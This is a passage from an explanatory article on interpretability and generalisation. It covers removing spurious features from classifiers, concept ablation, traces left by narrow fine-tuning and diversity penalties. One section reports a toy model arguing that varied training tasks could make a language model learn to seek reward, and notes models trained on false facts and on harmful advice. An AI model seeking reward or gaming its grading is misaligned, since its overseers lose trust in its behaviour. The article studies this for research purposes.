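| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

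The first two figures for the original classifier imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After the researchers removed features by hand and retrained it, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though they used no new labelled examples. Like the person who picked the coin image for ACE, the researchers used their judgement to supply information that the training data lacked.

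This experiment concerns interpretability as well as generalisation, because people described the features accurately enough to choose which to remove, and removing those had the intended effect. The researchers tried the same with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Broad pretraining had therefore not given this model readable neurons, although its activations, like CLIP's, contained readable directions.

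The test was easier than a real search for an unknown shortcut would be. The people who judged the features had chosen gender as the shortcut, and gender is easy to recognise in a biography. Marks and colleagues argue that their method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but this experiment can't show how well it would work for someone who didn't know the shortcut. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its training text.

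### Blocking a direction during training

Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 76% to 89%, and we can see a possible reason in the model with two inputs. The easy input keeps the weight on the hard one small, so if we remove the easy input once the model is 95% confident, its confidence drops to 57%. If training then continues without the easy input, the weight on the hard input grows until the model is 95% confident again from that input alone.

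Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses interpretability to improve generalisation. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, people label directions in the model's activations as particular concepts, and the method removes the unwanted ones during fine-tuning. Hilton and colleagues made a similar edit to a finished network when they removed its buzzsaw feature. When the edit happens during training, the model can't reduce its loss by using that direction, so the gradient strengthens other features instead. The training data doesn't need conflict examples, but the method can only block concepts that people have already identified.

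The method can also remove useful information. In a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors, a direction for hospitals might be a legitimate clue to a person's profession as well as part of a shortcut. The 2026 paper proposes an alternative that finds the direction without labels, from the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. It then changes the gradients instead of the activations, so training doesn't strengthen the spurious connection and the model keeps what it learned about the concept in pretraining. Nobody has to understand the direction for the alternative to work, so its success would be evidence about generalisation rather than interpretability.

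### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow data can also leave traces that are unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents, and six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word. The last had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

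The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens and calculated the average difference:

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. The model trained on number lists predicted words such as "cat" and "kitty", and one that had learned false facts about baking predicted words such as "culinary". The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the models generated text. This led the model trained on number lists to bring cats into a joke that was supposed to be about a barista and a quantum physicist.

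These traces helped an AI agent based on GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained on. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces make a model's training history interpretable, but they don't show what a neuron responds to. Labelling the baking direction "active on text about cakes" would be inaccurate, because the difference also appears on unrelated text.

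The researchers suspect that the models overfit to whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss on all of them by making baking words more likely in every context. When the researchers removed the difference from the models' activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as we would expect if they had overfit.

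Unrelated texts act as conflict examples, because making baking words more likely in them is a mistake. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model learned the intended material less well. Making the fine-tuning examples more varied helped somewhat. The researchers warn that other differences may remain, so narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to interpret than models that learned the same behaviour through broader training.

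### When the common signal is the reward

In CoinRun, moving the coin helped because some levels then contradicted the rule "go right". Reinforcement learning can't contradict the rule "seek reward" in the same way, because reward determines which behaviour training strengthens. *Physics of RL*, an online post from 2026, uses a toy model to argue that more varied tasks could make a language model more likely to seek reward. The post does not test this hypothesis on real models.

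In this model, an AI can do well at a task in two ways. It can use reward-seeking reasoning, which means thinking about how the task will be graded and acting on that, or it can use skills suited to the task without thinking about reward. Both can eventually earn full reward, so which one the AI ends up using depends on which starts out better, which improves faster, and how much training on one task affects behaviour on others.

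A simplified example with invented numbers shows how variety could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the AI reasons about reward, and measure changes in its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose that reward-seeking gives an early advantage on each task, that training on that task adds 0.5 to the log-odds before the other skills catch up, and that each additional task adds 0.05 through transfer. If *p* starts at 0.1%, the final probabilities are as follows.

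| Number of tasks | Total added to log-odds | Final probability of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19% |
| 200 | 10.45 | 97% |

The advantage is the same on every task, but a habit that transfers accumulates it across tasks. In the post's fuller model, more variety is needed as the starting probability falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with differing tasks gave a similar result.

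The conclusion depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average at the start and transferring at least as well as the other skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the AI when it does think about reward, that the effects of different tasks simply add up, and that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic. It cites cases where reward-seeking reasoning appeared in real training, but those cases don't show that varied tasks caused it.

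One reader objected that the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn, which could favour either kind of reasoning. Another objection was that arithmetic also transfers between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favour the general skills its designers want as much as a concern with reward. The post's author adds that a reward-seeking AI could still behave well in new situations, so the model doesn't predict whether the result would be harmful.

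The post proposes testing the hypothesis by fine-tuning language models so that reward-seeking gives them a known advantage, then training them on different numbers of tasks. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) argues more generally that in reinforcement learning, a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it used causal reasoning or a correlational shortcut to reach it. Both arguments are about what a model learns to do, not whether people can interpret its features.

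### Training models to be different

Researchers can also encourage a network to learn different features without changing its data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained several networks one after another and penalised each for representing the data in the same way as an earlier one:

loss = task loss + γ × similarity

The similarity measure, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how alike each network's activations are for every pair of examples. It is high when two networks group the examples the same way, even if they use different neurons.

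The penalty worked well for images. Yunis trained networks on small ImageNet pictures, then fitted a linear probe to their combined activations to classify CIFAR-100 pictures. The probe reached 35.7% accuracy with networks trained using the penalty, 29.8% with networks trained independently, and 25.1% with a single wider network.

For language, Yunis trained small transformers on a collection of simple stories and tested their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. The cross-entropy loss was 7.68 for models trained independently and 7.69 for models trained with the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. Four other versions of the penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Yunis also tried rewarding models for making different predictions and giving more weight to words that earlier models had predicted poorly, which gave losses between 7.65 and 7.69. Training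 several models instead of one wider model helped, as it had with images, but none of the methods for making the models more diverse clearly helped further.

Yunis's explanation is that the language models satisfied the penalty without learning anything new. Their activations became less similar, but the gradients of their task loss stayed similar, which suggests their predictions depended on much the same information. Predicting text may also take up more of a small model's capacity than classifying images does, leaving less room for alternative features.

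We can conclude little about large language models from this result. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 2,200 tokens, so even the best of these models were very poor at predicting the test text. Yunis measured only generalisation, not whether people could interpret the features. All the language models also trained on the same stories, so the experiment doesn't show how training on more varied text would have changed the result.
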